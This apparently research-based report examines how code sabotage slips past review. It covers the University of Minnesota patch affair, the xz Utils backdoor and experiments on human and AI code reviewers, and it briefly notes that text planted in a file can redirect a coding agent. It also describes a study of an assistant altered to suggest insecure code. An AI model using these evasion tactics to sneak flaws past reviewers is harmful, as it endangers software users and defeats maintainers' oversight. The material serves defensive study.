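The affair became public in April 2021 because of patches that were not part of the experiment. On 6 April, the same research group sent five patches based on a new bug-finding tool. Edge (2021), in *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers*, reported that two developers questioned one of them, which changed how the kernel's network file system handles authorisation. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, took it for another experiment, and Edge also wrote that it was "not an honest mistake".

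Sophos' *Linux team in public bust up over fake patches to introduce bugs* (2021) quotes the argument that followed. The contributor protested that the group's members were not kernel experts, had sent the patches to get feedback, and had been given no benefit of the doubt. Kroah-Hartman replied that the group had publicly admitted to knowingly sending faulty patches and was now sending "obviously-incorrect patches again", and asked what he was supposed to think. He banned all further contributions from the university and prepared to undo 190 of its earlier patches.

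The new patches turned out not to be sabotage. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) describes them as superfluous and of poor quality but sent in good faith, and the August 2020 patches as the only deliberately flawed ones the university ever submitted. One commenter on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) called the April patches so bad that they were "indistinguishable from bad faith acting". Kroah-Hartman's suspicion was reasonable given what he knew about the group, but it was wrong, and nothing in the code could have shown him that.

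Other developers doubted from the start that affiliation was a good test. Al Viro (2021) called it "nonsense" to reject patches from the university by default, because someone there might report a real bug and send a correct fix. Kees Cook wrote for the advisory board on 22 April that the vast majority of the university's patches seemed to be in good faith.

The board had to re-review 435 commits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*, and more than 80 developers helped. They judged each patch by its code. Kroah-Hartman dropped his plan to undo the old patches that proved valid and removed the faulty ones, adding a proper fix where needed. TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'* puts the final number removed at 37. If the university's account is right, all 37 were ordinary mistakes by people trying to help,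 and had passed review the first time. Undoing all 190 patches without reading them would have discarded about 150 sound changes, some of which presumably fixed real bugs.

### The ethical objections

In December 2020, Sarah Jamie Lewis and other security researchers wrote to the conference's chairs that Wu and Lu appeared to have experimented on open-source developers (*Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*). Wu and Lu went to their university's ethics board only after the experiment, and it ruled that the study was not research on human subjects. The conference committee at first accepted that ruling, but later found that the board had received too little detail about the experiment.

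The committee concluded that the paper breached the Menlo Report, the US guidelines for ethical research on computing. The researchers had deceived people who had not consented, had never debriefed them, and had risked putting bugs into critical software. The committee believed an experiment on a simulated project would have been at least as informative and much less risky. The researchers withdrew the paper before the committee could vote on retracting it.

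In *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021) the researchers apologised and explained that they had not asked permission because the maintainers would have been watching for the patches. One LWN reader thought the outrage was excessive and compared the study to the fake phishing emails that employers send to test their staff. Another answered that someone senior authorises those tests, which seems the better argument. The researchers could likewise have asked a few senior kernel developers for permission without telling the reviewers.

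### What a match leaves open

How much a mismatch should worry a reviewer depends on whether the description claims a change the code lacks or omits one it contains, and on what the omitted change does. Among agents, the first kind is the most common and mostly means that the work is unfinished. Leaving out a rename is careless, but an unmentioned change to who can log in, what the program runs or where it sends data is a reason to stop the merge until the author explains it, though the explanation may well be innocent. The PHP commit was an extreme case because no innocent explanation would have fit.

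A match between the description and the code is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same person writes both. The message on the attacker's second PHP commit accurately said that it undid an earlier commit, but that earlier commit was Popov's removal of the backdoor. The Minnesota patches did fix the bugs they named. Comparing the description with the edits works only if the reviewer also understands how each edit affects the rest of the program. A reviewer can miss a flaw that depends on code outside the diff, even when the description seems to account honestly for every line.

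Suppose the description of the invoice fix had said "Renames a variable, retries failed loads and removes a duplicate permission check" instead of "Also some clean-up". It would then cover every edit. A saboteur could write that sentence as easily as a careful colleague, but it would still help the reviewer, who could check the code to see whether the permission check really was a duplicate. A single export page that never checks permissions would show that it wasn't.

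## What an author's record can show: the xz Utils backdoor

If a careful colleague and a saboteur could write the same description, the obvious way to tell them apart is to look at the author's past work. Someone whose last fifty changes were sound can clearly program and knows the code base. Most reviewers would also assume that they mean well.

Volunteer projects depend heavily on that last assumption. A company knows who its programmers are and can take them to court, whereas many open-source developers never meet. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the critical path to implant backdoors* that people earn trust in these projects through useful contributions. A contributor who earns enough trust may become a maintainer, who can merge changes and publish releases. The attacker behind the xz Utils backdoor was merging changes about fourteen months after sending a first patch,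 and then did useful work for another year before planting anything harmful.

### Two years of useful work

xz Utils is a set of free tools for compressing files, and many basic parts of Linux systems use it. In 2021 its maintainer was Lasse Collin, who worked on it unpaid. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), a contributor using the name Jia Tan sent a first patch to the project's mailing list on 29 October 2021. It added a small file of settings for text editors. More patches followed, which seem fine even in retrospect, and Collin merged the first of them in February 2022.

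That April an account named Jigar Kumar began complaining that one of Jia Tan's patches had not been merged, although Collin had already merged four others. On 19 May someone calling himself Dennis Ens asked whether the Java version of xz still had a maintainer. Collin apologised for his slowness, wrote that his resources were too limited, and mentioned that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. Kumar replied in June that nothing would progress until there was a new maintainer. Collin answered that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do. He added that this was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens expressed sympathy and asked why Collin did not pass the project on. By 29 June Collin was describing Jia Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already".

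The handover took months. In November 2022 Collin changed the address for bug reports to one that reached both him and Jia Tan, and by 30 December Jia Tan was merging commits directly. Jia Tan went on to package and sign five releases, according to review notes Collin later published on the website of Tukaani, the project behind xz. In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) classified the lines Jia Tan changed and found that most were documentation and translations. Jia Tan also answered users' questions and reviewed other people's code reasonably well.

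### The compromised releases

Eight commits added the backdoor in early 2024. Jia Tan published the first two releases containing it, 5.6.0 on 24 February and 5.6.1 on 9 March. Jia Tan and another contributor, Hans Jansen, then pressed several Linux distributions (ready-made versions of the operating system, such as Debian and Fedora) to adopt the new releases. Collin suspected nothing, and when he proposed an update to the Linux kernel's list of maintainers on 20 March, he wrote in *MAINTAINERS*, "Nowadays Jia Tan is the other maintainer."

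Andres Freund, who develops the PostgreSQL database at Microsoft, found the backdoor because remote logins on his Debian systems were using too much processor time. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, his public disclosure of 29 March, Freund (2024) reported that a failed login took 0.299 seconds normally and 0.807 seconds with the new xz. He had also seen errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. He first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's copy, but the malicious code came from xz itself.

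Freund also considered whether the committer was guilty or someone had taken over their computer. He thought a takeover was less likely, because the committer had spent weeks discussing supposed fixes for the errors on various mailing lists. An intruder would have had trouble keeping that up unnoticed. The record therefore helped to establish intent, but only after someone had found the backdoor by other means.

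The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's alert, *Reported Supply Chain Compromise Affecting XZ Utils Data Compression Library, CVE-2024-3094* (2024), came out the same day and recommended going back to an uncompromised version, such as 5.4.6. Jia Tan had packaged that version too. The backdoored versions had reached only test and development editions of the main distributions, and Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor.

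### How the warning signs looked at the time

With hindsight, the emails to Collin look like a campaign. The journalist Brian Krebs, cited in *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, observed that many of the addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in data breaches. But someone reading the mailing list in 2022 would have seen impatient users, as any widely used project has, with a reasonable complaint, since Collin agreed that he was short of time. Russ Allbery, writing on a Debian mailing list, called it a "sad irony" that Collin had followed the usual advice to overloaded maintainers, to take on a co-maintainer and not hold up work they have no time to vet. Lucas (2024), replying in *Validating tarballs against git repositories*, thought Ens's email looked suspicious "in retrospect".

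Sincere people make the same suggestion. The day after Freund's disclosure, Jeffrey Walton proposed in the same email thread that Collin turn the project over to a body like the Linux Foundation, because it needed more oversight than he could give it (Wichmann 2024). Ens had asked for much the same thing, but without naming a reputable recipient.

Jia Tan's conduct was also hard to interpret. Przymus and Durieux list a rapid growth in expertise and an unusual amount of time spent on the project as signs that look suspicious in hindsight, but concede that keen, skilled contributors often show both. Jia Tan took over the releases, the website and the contact addresses, but a legitimate successor would do the same. Jia Tan was sometimes difficult to work with, in ways most programmers have seen in a colleague. Collin's notes describe code additions that he thought useless and accepted only because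 Jia Tan kept insisting. On another occasion, Jia Tan would not admit to a trivial packaging mistake, even though admitting it would have ended Collin's questions. Collin compared the package with one he had built himself, found nothing else wrong and let the release go ahead.

Hans Jansen's role is still unclear. In June 2023 he sent patches that made one of xz's calculations faster, and Collin reworked them before they went in. The backdoor later depended on the feature they added. Jansen now looks like an accomplice because he had little other history online and came back in 2024 to promote the backdoored release. At the time of the patches, he looked like the many contributors who fix one thing that bothers them and leave. Przymus and Durieux still do not know whether the patches were a genuine improvement.

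Jia Tan's record was part of the reason one request was approved. In July 2023 Jia Tan asked for the new feature to be left out of the tests run by OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source programs on large numbers of generated inputs, citing a technical incompatibility. A program confirmed that Jia Tan had contributed to xz before and was one of its listed contacts, then labelled the request ready to merge, and approval came quickly. Lins and colleagues believe that the change helped the backdoor escape detection later. But the incompatibility was real, and a Google engineer later explained that each project decides what OSS-Fuzz tests, so an honest maintainer could have made the same request and had it approved.

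Even sabotage could look like an accident. In late February 2024 a commit added a stray character to a build file, which disabled an optional security feature. Collin calls this sabotage in his notes, which also record many of Jia Tan's ordinary mistakes, including a copy-and-paste error, a memory leak in a test and a bug number with a digit missing. A reviewer who had been correcting such mistakes for two years would have had no reason to treat one more typo differently.

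The Valgrind errors that appeared in early March were the best chance to catch the backdoor before Freund did. But new releases often cause errors, and Jia Tan responded as a conscientious maintainer would, with explanations and fixes. Some of the fixes from those days were for real bugs.

### Going back over the record

Once the backdoor was public, the same record counted against its author. Richard W.M. Jones, whom Jia Tan had emailed about updating Fedora, wrote that anything by "Jia Tan" or "Hans Jansen" was now "suspect until proven otherwise". James (2024) quoted his message on a Fedora mailing list. Collin then had to check more than a year of commits. He published the first draft of his notes in mid-April and the finished version on 29 May, along with new, clean releases, as he explains under his username in Larhzu (2024), *xz backdoor*.

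Collin judged most of the commits "OK". Several that outsiders had found sinister had ordinary explanations. He had asked for some large, frightening-looking changes to the decompression code himself. A shortened security policy, the subject of much speculation, came after he had asked for simpler forms elsewhere in the project. Even knowing for certain that the author was a saboteur, somebody still had to read the code to find out which changes were sabotage.

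In November 2021, Jia Tan replaced a function in another project, libarchive, with a less secure one. The change passed review without raising suspicion, and Lins and colleagues could not say whether it was related to the later attack on xz Utils.

The time stamps on commits also misled people. In April 2024 Alejandro Colomar noticed that a few of Jia Tan's commits had an unusual time zone, and suspected that they were made during trips to an intelligence agency. Hess (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, replied that Collin had processed many of these commits, which would have given them his time zone. Two days later Colomar (2024) checked again, found that Jia Tan had reapplied some of Collin's commits with their original times, and withdrew the theory as "a red herring". Bachmeyer (2024) noted that the theory had already received "quite a bit of press". Colomar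 was an experienced developer with plenty of time to study a known attacker, so a reviewer with ten minutes for an ordinary pull request would probably do worse.

### Looking for unusual commits automatically

A program can compare far more commits than a person can. Ganz and colleagues built one that looks for backdoors mainly by examining a project's history rather than the meaning of its code. It links each commit to its author, the files and functions it changed, and the commits before and after it. It also uses details such as the commit's message, time of day and size, and the author's location and account age. A neural network learned what normal development looks like from 90 projects, and it flags commits that deviate unusually far from it. Time of day is one clue it can use. In the PHP backdoor of 2021, the first malicious commit arrived at about six in the morning, while the previous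 twenty by the developer named as its author had all come after six in the evening.

The researchers tested it on 19 projects with real backdoors and 6,656 commits in total. They compared it with two earlier approaches, a statistical tool by Goyal and colleagues and hand-written rules by Gonzalez and colleagues. They had to rebuild the rules because the code was not public.

| Method | Backdoors found, of 19 | False alarm rate, all commits together | False alarm rate, average of the projects |
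|---|---|---|---|
| Ganz and colleagues | 15 | 0.70% | 10.75% |
| Gonzalez and colleagues | 5 | 3.96% | 9.77% |
| Goyal and colleagues | 3 | 6.97% | 6.68% |

The network found 15 of the 19 cases, but 11 of those 15 were small projects that a single piece of malware had infected automatically, and six of the 11 consisted of one commit each. In the eight larger projects, it found only four of the eight backdoors. Ganz and colleagues report that maintainers had planted two of the four it missed, which left the network with little basis for flagging the author. They did not test it on the xz backdoor, which came a year later, but by 2024 Jia Tan was also a maintainer and had been the project's most active contributor for much of the previous year.

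The false alarms are also a bigger problem than the 0.70% rate suggests. Ganz and colleagues count 47 false alarms and 15 backdoors found, so about three alarms in four were false. The rates they list for the individual projects imply more false alarms, roughly 150. The test contained one backdoor for every 350 commits, while most projects have none, so in everyday use nearly every alarm would be false. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026) look for backdoors by running the program instead, and in *Not In My Git Yard* they likewise write that the approach "still yields many false alarms".

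Ganz and colleagues propose using the network only to choose which commits deserve a closer look. That seems right, as long as the commits it doesn't flag still get a normal review. Otherwise a maintainer who turned saboteur would benefit from the tool.

### What profiling costs newcomers

One of the backdoors the network caught was a commit to the Gentoo distribution's copy of systemd, a piece of system software. Ganz and colleagues call it highly suspicious because the committer had never contributed to the project and had changed a file that people rarely touch. Plenty of honest first contributions fit that description. A tool that also uses account age and location will tend to single out beginners and people who live somewhere unusual for the project, and they would face extra questions even if the tool never caught anyone.

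Przymus and Durieux similarly say that too much scrutiny drives away valuable contributors and slows the project, while too little leaves it exposed. For a project like xz, too much scrutiny was as dangerous as too little, because Collin's lack of help gave the attacker an opening. Account age would not have clearly identified the culprits either. Of the 24 developers active on xz in the months after Jansen's patches, 19 had accounts from before 2021, and Przymus and Durieux found no direct links between Jia Tan and any of the other accounts.

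Projects could also check contributors' identities. Debian's package maintainers already meet in person and inspect each other's identity documents, and Lins and colleagues suggest that projects could ask for digital proof of identity before promoting anyone to maintainer. Limiting the check to promotions would spare people who only want to fix a bug. But criminals can steal identities, and someone who proves their identity can still take a bribe or give in to threats. Publishing the names of people who work on privacy software could also expose them to persecution in some countries. Lins and colleagues also recommend paying maintainers properly, so that they have time to review changes and less need to hand over security-critical work to people they cannot fully trust. This would place no burden on newcomers, but it would require funding.

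### When the author is an AI agent

Jia Tan used a grammar checker and apparently automatic translation to find easy contributions. Przymus and Durieux warn that language models could make it much easier to build a false reputation this way. They propose crediting automated changes to the tool rather than the person running it, so that nobody gains trust for work a machine did. Projects already do this with Dependabot, a program that proposes updates to outdated components.

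The tool would then have a record of its own, which is harder to interpret than a person's. A product such as Claude Code keeps its name while the model inside it changes, and each developer gives it different instructions and permissions. Qu and colleagues ran the same model in several frameworks and showed that such differences matter a great deal. A hundred good pull requests from an agent are therefore weak evidence about the next one if someone has since changed the model, the framework or the instructions. An attacker can also plant text in a file that redirects an agent for a single session, regardless of how it behaved in the others.

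When an agent's setup stays the same, its record can be more informative than a human's. Thousands of runs with one model and one set of instructions give a usable estimate of how often the agent breaks a build or edits files it should have left alone. To calculate these rates, a project would have to store the model version, framework and instructions with every commit, not just the agent's name. The rates would still cover only the kinds of task the agent had already done. The record of the person who launched the agent is also useful, mainly as a sign of how carefully they check its work before submitting it.

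## What human reviewers notice, and how the size of a change affects it

Code needs review even when its author has a good record. Researchers measure how much reviewers catch by planting a flaw in a code change and counting how many reviewers report it. Unlike the kernel developers in the Minnesota affair, these reviewers have agreed to take part, and the flaws they miss can't reach anyone's software.

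### Reviewing without a warning

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people to review about 140 lines of Java for a program that manages employees' holidays. Of the reviewers, 105 had at least three years of professional experience. The researchers told them the study was about improving code review, without mentioning security.

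Each participant saw one of two versions. In one, the program pasted a user's text straight into a database query, which let the user alter the query. This well-known flaw is called SQL injection. In the other, the program accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could benefit by entering a negative one. Both flaws come from failing to check input, and neither takes deep security expertise to spot.

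After the review, the researchers told everyone that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again.

| Planted flaw | Participants | Found it unprompted | Found it after the warning | Never found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 (65%) | 13 | 15 |
| Unchecked number | 66 | 14 (21%) | 7 | 45 |
| Total | 146 | 66 (45%) | 20 | 60 |

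Even when they knew the change contained a flaw, 41% of the participants missed it, though the change was short enough to read in a few minutes. Most of those who found it on the second look said they had needed a reminder to think about security. One said they had been "looking mainly for good programming practices".

The experiment had no group that reread the change without a warning, so the second reading alone may have helped some of the 20. But the change also contained an ordinary bug, which 76 people found on the first reading and nobody found on the second. Rereading alone therefore seems to have done little, although the participants were looking for something else by then.

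People who often reviewed code, or who thought about vulnerabilities when writing their own, were better at spotting them. Familiarity with the type of flaw also mattered a great deal. SQL injection has a recognisable pattern, but an unchecked number looks like any other number, so the reviewer has to notice that the check is missing.

The missing permission check in the invoice program is more like the unchecked number, because nothing in the finished function looks dangerous. But the diff marks the deleted line with a minus sign, which it can't do for a check that nobody wrote. So reviewers would probably catch the deletion more than 21% of the time, at least in a diff that short.

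### Asking for a security review

Many reviewers may miss flaws because they are thinking about something else. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested whether telling them to look for flaws helps, using 150 people and a 160-line change that let users register for a web service. The change had two flaws. It logged the user's email address and unencrypted password when a database error occurred, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an algorithm that has been unsafe for years.

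One group received no special instructions. Another was asked to focus on security and given a definition of a vulnerability. The other two got the same request plus a checklist, which had either 22 items or only the seven relevant to this change. Both checklists came from a list written by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. The longer one included items about both flaws, and the researchers tailored the shorter one to those flaws.

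| Instructions | Participants | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Focus on security | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Focus on security, 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Focus on security, seven-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The abstract mistakenly reports that the instruction made people eight times as likely to find a vulnerability. Eight is the ratio of the odds. Without instructions, eight people found at least one flaw and 25 found none, so the odds were 0.32. In the other three groups combined, 84 found at least one and 33 found none, so the odds were 2.55, about eight times as high. The probability rose from 24% to 72%, a threefold gain, which is still large for one sentence of instructions.

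The only reviewer in the unprompted group to notice the password in the log worked at a bank that warns its staff about this mistake. Nine of the others in the group said they had been concentrating on things other than security. Some reviewers also assume that security is someone else's job. One participant who missed MD5 expected "some separate security assessment".

Neither checklist made a significant difference. Of the 76 people who had one, 32 thought it had helped, though ten said they could find the flaws without it. A checklist can remind reviewers to ask whether an algorithm is safe, but they still have to know the answer. One participant considered the question and decided that MD5 was a good choice. The comparison involved only 117 people, so it could have missed a small benefit.

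A project could easily use its review instructions to ask reviewers to look for security problems. The experiment doesn't show how long the effect would last, because each participant received the request once, just before a single review. It measured only how many participants found the planted flaws, and reviewers who are looking for problems may also raise more false alarms.

### Where the 200-line advice comes from

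A widely quoted rule is that reviewers should not have to read more than about 200 lines at a time. It comes from a study at Cisco that ended in May 2006. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* reports that 50 developers on the company's teleconferencing software took part for ten months, and that the study collected data from 2,500 reviews. According to the key passage, as quoted in *We 3.5x'd Our Pull Requests with AI*, an undated blog post about projects at the software company Lunar Logic, reviews of fewer than 200 lines found defects at a high rate, "often several times the average", and no review of more than 250 lines found more than 37 defects per 1,000 lines.

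The study supports the rule less strongly than its size suggests. Smart Bear, which ran it, sells code review software, and CMCrossroads, which published the same account, confirms that the Cisco developers were using Smart Bear's product. Nobody had planted flaws in the code, so the number the reviewers missed is unknown.

Measuring defects per 1,000 lines also favours small changes. One defect in a 20-line change gives a rate of 50 per 1,000 lines, which is higher than in any of the large reviews. A 1,000-line change would need 50 defects to match it. The highest rates would therefore come from small reviews even if reviewers read every line with equal care. Large changes may also contain more routine code, with fewer defects to find. People probably do review short changes better, but these figures can't show that 200 lines is a threshold.

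*The effects of change decomposition on code review* (Di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli in which reviewers did significantly better on small changes than on longer, more complex ones.

Coding agents may be making the problem worse. The Lunar Logic post compares two similar projects, one from before the company adopted Claude and one in which Claude wrote all the code. The median pull request grew from 66 lines to 210, and the average from 232 to 817. The share of tiny pull requests fell from one in five to one in twenty. The post's full title adds that the company now catches fewer bugs, but the author measured only the size of the changes and inferred the drop in bugs caught from the Cisco study. Two projects at one company are also weak evidence. In Ogenrwot and Businge's much larger sample, people's pull requests tended to touch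 more files than agents' did.

### File order and working memory

Review tools usually list the changed files alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested whether a file's position affects which bugs reviewers find. They gave 106 people a change of five short files, with one bug in the first file and a different bug in the last. They swapped those two files for about half the participants.

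One bug was a condition that left out a boundary case, so some customers did not get their discount. 34 of 56 people (61%) found it when it was in the first file, and 18 of 50 (36%) found it when it was in the last. The paper correctly describes this as 64% lower odds, but the share of people who found the bug fell by about two fifths. The other bug was a missing `break`, a command that stops a program from running on into the next case. 52% of people found it in the first file and 43% in the last, a difference that could be due to chance. On average, the first file was on the screen for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1.

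The five files totaled only about 250 lines. With a longer list, reviewers might run out of patience as well as time. Fregnan and colleagues found that later files also received fewer comments in 219,476 pull requests from Java projects, even after accounting for how much of each file had changed and whether it was a test.

Working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind during a task, also limits reviewers. In the experiment by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, as described by Fregnan and colleagues, reviewers with more working memory were better at finding "delocalized" defects, which a reviewer can recognise only by combining code from different places. Working memory made little difference for other defects.

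The deleted permission check can be a delocalised defect, because the reviewer has to remember which pages that call `export_invoice` do their own check. If other parts of the diff require similar effort, the reviewer has less memory available for this one.

The largest recent study found much smaller effects, but it used a much rougher measure. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. It counted a file as having a hidden bug if the next pull request to change that file included a bug fix in it, identified by words such as "fix" or "error" in the commit message. By this test, 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of those in thirtieth had a hidden bug. A test that classes more than half of all files as buggy must also pick up many bugs unrelated to the earlier review.

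Rahman and colleagues found hidden-bug rates above 60% in pull requests with two or three files, 35.1% in those with ten, and near 60% again in those with more than twenty. They suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context. Changes that touch ten files may also be of a different kind, and the researchers warn against treating ten as an ideal.

In their data, each extra file in a pull request lowered any given file's odds of receiving a comment by about 8.7%. If the effect is constant, adding ten files cuts those odds by about 60%. Files that received comments were no less likely to need a fix later, possibly because reviewers comment most on the code that is hardest to get right.

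### What reviewers think of large diffs

Reviewers' impressions of what makes a diff hard to review are a poor substitute for these measurements. In an earlier survey of 1,355 developers, Rahman and colleagues found that only 10.2% considered alphabetical order the best way to order files in a diff. More than half said it made them jump between unrelated files and contributed to fatigue, and 63.9% were worried or unsure about whether it made them miss bugs.

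The people in Fregnan and colleagues' experiment were much more confident. After seeing where the bugs were, 72.6% said that the position of the boundary bug had not influenced whether they found it, but the results show that it had for some of them. People may accept that order affects reviewers in general without noticing when it affects them.

Di Biase and colleagues also asked reviewers for their impressions of a mixed change, which some had read as one pull request and others as two. The two groups gave significantly different answers about how well the change was structured and whether it covered too many features, but not about how hard it was to understand or navigate. They also did not differ in how many bugs they found.

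### What unrequested edits cost the reviewer

That experiment is the closest of these to the problem of unrequested changes. Di Biase and colleagues asked 28 developers and students to review about 100 changed lines in a small arcade game. The changes mixed a new feature with a refactoring, which professional developers consider especially hard to review. The researchers planted three bugs, then gave half the participants everything in a single pull request and the other half the feature and the refactoring separately.

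Out of a possible 42 bugs per group, the group with the tangled version found 20 in total and the other group found 17. Reviews took an average of about 14 minutes for the tangled version and 13 for the separate ones. Neither difference was significant. But the group with the tangled version raised six false alarms, while the other group raised one. In one false alarm, a reviewer objected that only one class used a certain method, when several others did too.

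The experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a moderate effect on the number of bugs found, and six false alarms is also a small number. An earlier study with students by Tao and Kim, which di Biase and colleagues set out to replicate, did find that people performed review tasks better when changes were separated.

Both groups also had to read the same code. Moving an unrequested refactoring into its own pull request makes each part easier to follow, but someone still has to review the refactoring. Leaving it out avoids that work, which is one argument for the limits some projects set on the size and scope of changes.

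In the invoice fix, the date format takes a few seconds to check. For the rename, the reviewer has to make sure that no line still uses the old name. The retry raises more questions, such as whether three attempts are too many and what the customer sees while the program waits. A reviewer could spend ten minutes on the retry, leave two thoughtful comments and feel that the review had been thorough, even though the deleted check needed that time most.

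Comments on the rename and the retry would be typical of code review. Mäntylä and Lassenius, in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified 759 defects from industrial and student reviews and found that 75% did not affect the software's visible behaviour, though fixing them made the code easier to understand or modify. Comments about security are much rarer. In the 2021 paper, Braz and colleagues cite a study of Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, in which about 1% of review comments concerned possible security flaws. An unrequested clean-up therefore adds more of the kind of material that reviewers already tend to comment on.

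Finding one problem can also lead a reviewer to stop looking for others. In that experiment, eight of the people who missed the unchecked number said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

A reviewer can partly compensate by first reading any edits that affect permissions, passwords or outside input, while attention is fresh, and leaving the renames until last. This is harder with a change like the 16,881-line restructuring described earlier, because the reviewer would first have to find those edits. It makes more sense to send back a change of that size and ask for only what the task required.

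### Who reads agents' pull requests

The experiments measure what one person notices, and most agent-written changes involve only one person. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida, 2026) examined 25,264 pull requests that GitHub Copilot, OpenAI Codex and Claude Code opened between May and July 2025. The pull requests came from 2,361 public projects, each with at least 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity.

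In 78.9% of cases, one person both reviewed the agent's work and added commits, though the count printed beside that figure gives 77.1%. In another 9.8%, one person reviewed the work without changing the code. The other 11.3% involved more than one person. Larger projects shared the work somewhat more, but a single reviewer was still the norm in projects of every size.

When the reviewer also edits the code, nobody else checks those edits. If that person is careless or malicious, the pull request has effectively had no independent review, even though GitHub shows a human reviewer.

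These numbers seem to conflict with Agarwal and colleagues' finding that more than half of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. The two studies probably define involvement differently. Raida also identified participants from records of who merged or closed each pull request, and a person can merge code without reading it.

Most reviewers leave little record of what they read. In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026), only 1,501 of 6,819 accepted agent-written pull requests, or 22%, had any review comments. Such low rates aren't unique to agent-written code. In the older Java projects that Fregnan and colleagues studied, people had commented on the code in just 12% of pull requests. The samples are too different to compare closely, and a reviewer who leaves no comments may have read every line and found nothing wrong.

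Projects merged agents' pull requests at almost the same rate whether one person or several handled them. In Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*, Raida said the rates were 81.2% for one person and 80.3% for several. A second reviewer may still help, because the data do not cover what happened after the merge and so can't show which group let more flaws through. The work also differed, since new features were most common among single reviewers and bug fixes were most common among groups.

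### From ordinary mistakes to sabotage

Nearly all of this evidence concerns ordinary mistakes, or flaws that researchers planted to resemble them. The limits on attention and memory should apply equally to sabotage, because the code is the same whether its author forgot to check a number or left the check out on purpose. For the same reason, a security instruction should also help reviewers notice sabotage, at least for the kinds of flaws tested, and it doesn't require them to suspect anyone.

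The detection rates apply less well to sabotage. Braz and colleagues chose common, well-documented flaws in both experiments and ran pilots to check how many people could find them. Reviewers would probably catch fewer flaws that a saboteur had tried to hide. Crude sabotage, such as the PHP backdoor, is much easier to catch.

Maintainers also work under different conditions from the study's participants. A maintainer may know every place that calls a function, which can make sabotage easier to catch, whereas the researchers wrote new code so that no participant would have an advantage. But the participants knew they were in a study and had only one short change to read. A maintainer with thirty pull requests waiting, nearly all of them harmless, has much less reason to expect a flaw in the next one.

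None of these participants had to decide whether a flaw was deliberate, either.

One older laboratory study, *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023), did involve deliberately harmful code. The researchers gave three programming tasks to 30 professional developers, 12 of them security experts. Some used an AI assistant that the researchers had altered to suggest insecure code. Those using a ChatGPT-like assistant accepted the insecure code in 70% to 90% of instances. They were more likely to produce insecure programs than people who used a simpler code-completion tool or no tool.

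These developers were accepting suggestions while trying to finish their own work, which is closer to approving an agent's commands than to reviewing a colleague's pull request. The assistants also dated from 2023, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. But the participants accepted most of the tampered suggestions even though they could read the code before using it and were going to put their own names on the result.

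## What automated reviewers catch in the code and in its behaviour

Developers who accept an assistant's code without studying it can at least have a program check it before the merge. An automated reviewer doesn't become less thorough after many pull requests, and it can find every call to a function faster than a person can. Some tools read the change, as a human reviewer does, while others run the program with and without the change and compare its behaviour.

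### Blocking a change and naming the flaw

In the earlier example from Chen and colleagues, CodeRabbit, a commercial AI tool with more than 300,000 installations on GitHub, blocked an unsafe pull request over an unrelated problem. A test that only counted blocked pull requests would have marked its answer as correct.

Chen and colleagues built a benchmark, MalPR-Bench, that scores whether a reviewer blocks a pull request separately from the reason it gives. It contains 89 unsafe pull requests and 50 harmless ones as controls. For each unsafe one, the researchers wrote down in advance the flaw that makes it unsafe, the descriptions of that flaw they would accept, and the evidence for it in the code. "Authorisation issue" is too vague to count, because the pull request's author wouldn't know what to repair. Identifying a different flaw in the same pull request doesn't count either, even if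 that flaw is real. Two AI models graded the reviews without knowing which tool had written them, and two people settled the disagreements.

The researchers also built their own reviewer, PRGuard. It first collects related code, such as functions that call the changed code and similar functions that perform a security check. A language model then describes what the change does and proposes possible flaws. In a separate step, the model looks for evidence for and against each flaw. PRGuard blocks the pull request only if the code supports every step from what an attacker controls to the resulting damage. If any step is unsupported, it leaves a comment instead. PRGuard also uses a list of 21 types of flaw. The researchers compiled this list from 14 of the 89 cases, so they left those 14 out of the tests.

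CodeRabbit limits how many reviews a user can run, so Chen and colleagues compared it with PRGuard on only 31 of the unsafe pull requests. In 19 of them, a project had fixed a security flaw incompletely and had to complete the fix later. The other 12 involved flaws that PRGuard itself had found in real projects while running on GPT-5.5. For the comparison, PRGuard ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Unsafe pull requests | CodeRabbit blocked | CodeRabbit named the flaw | PRGuard blocked | PRGuard named the flaw |
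|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 incomplete fixes | 14 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 12 flaws PRGuard had discovered | 10 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| All 31 | 24 | 16 | 22 | 22 |

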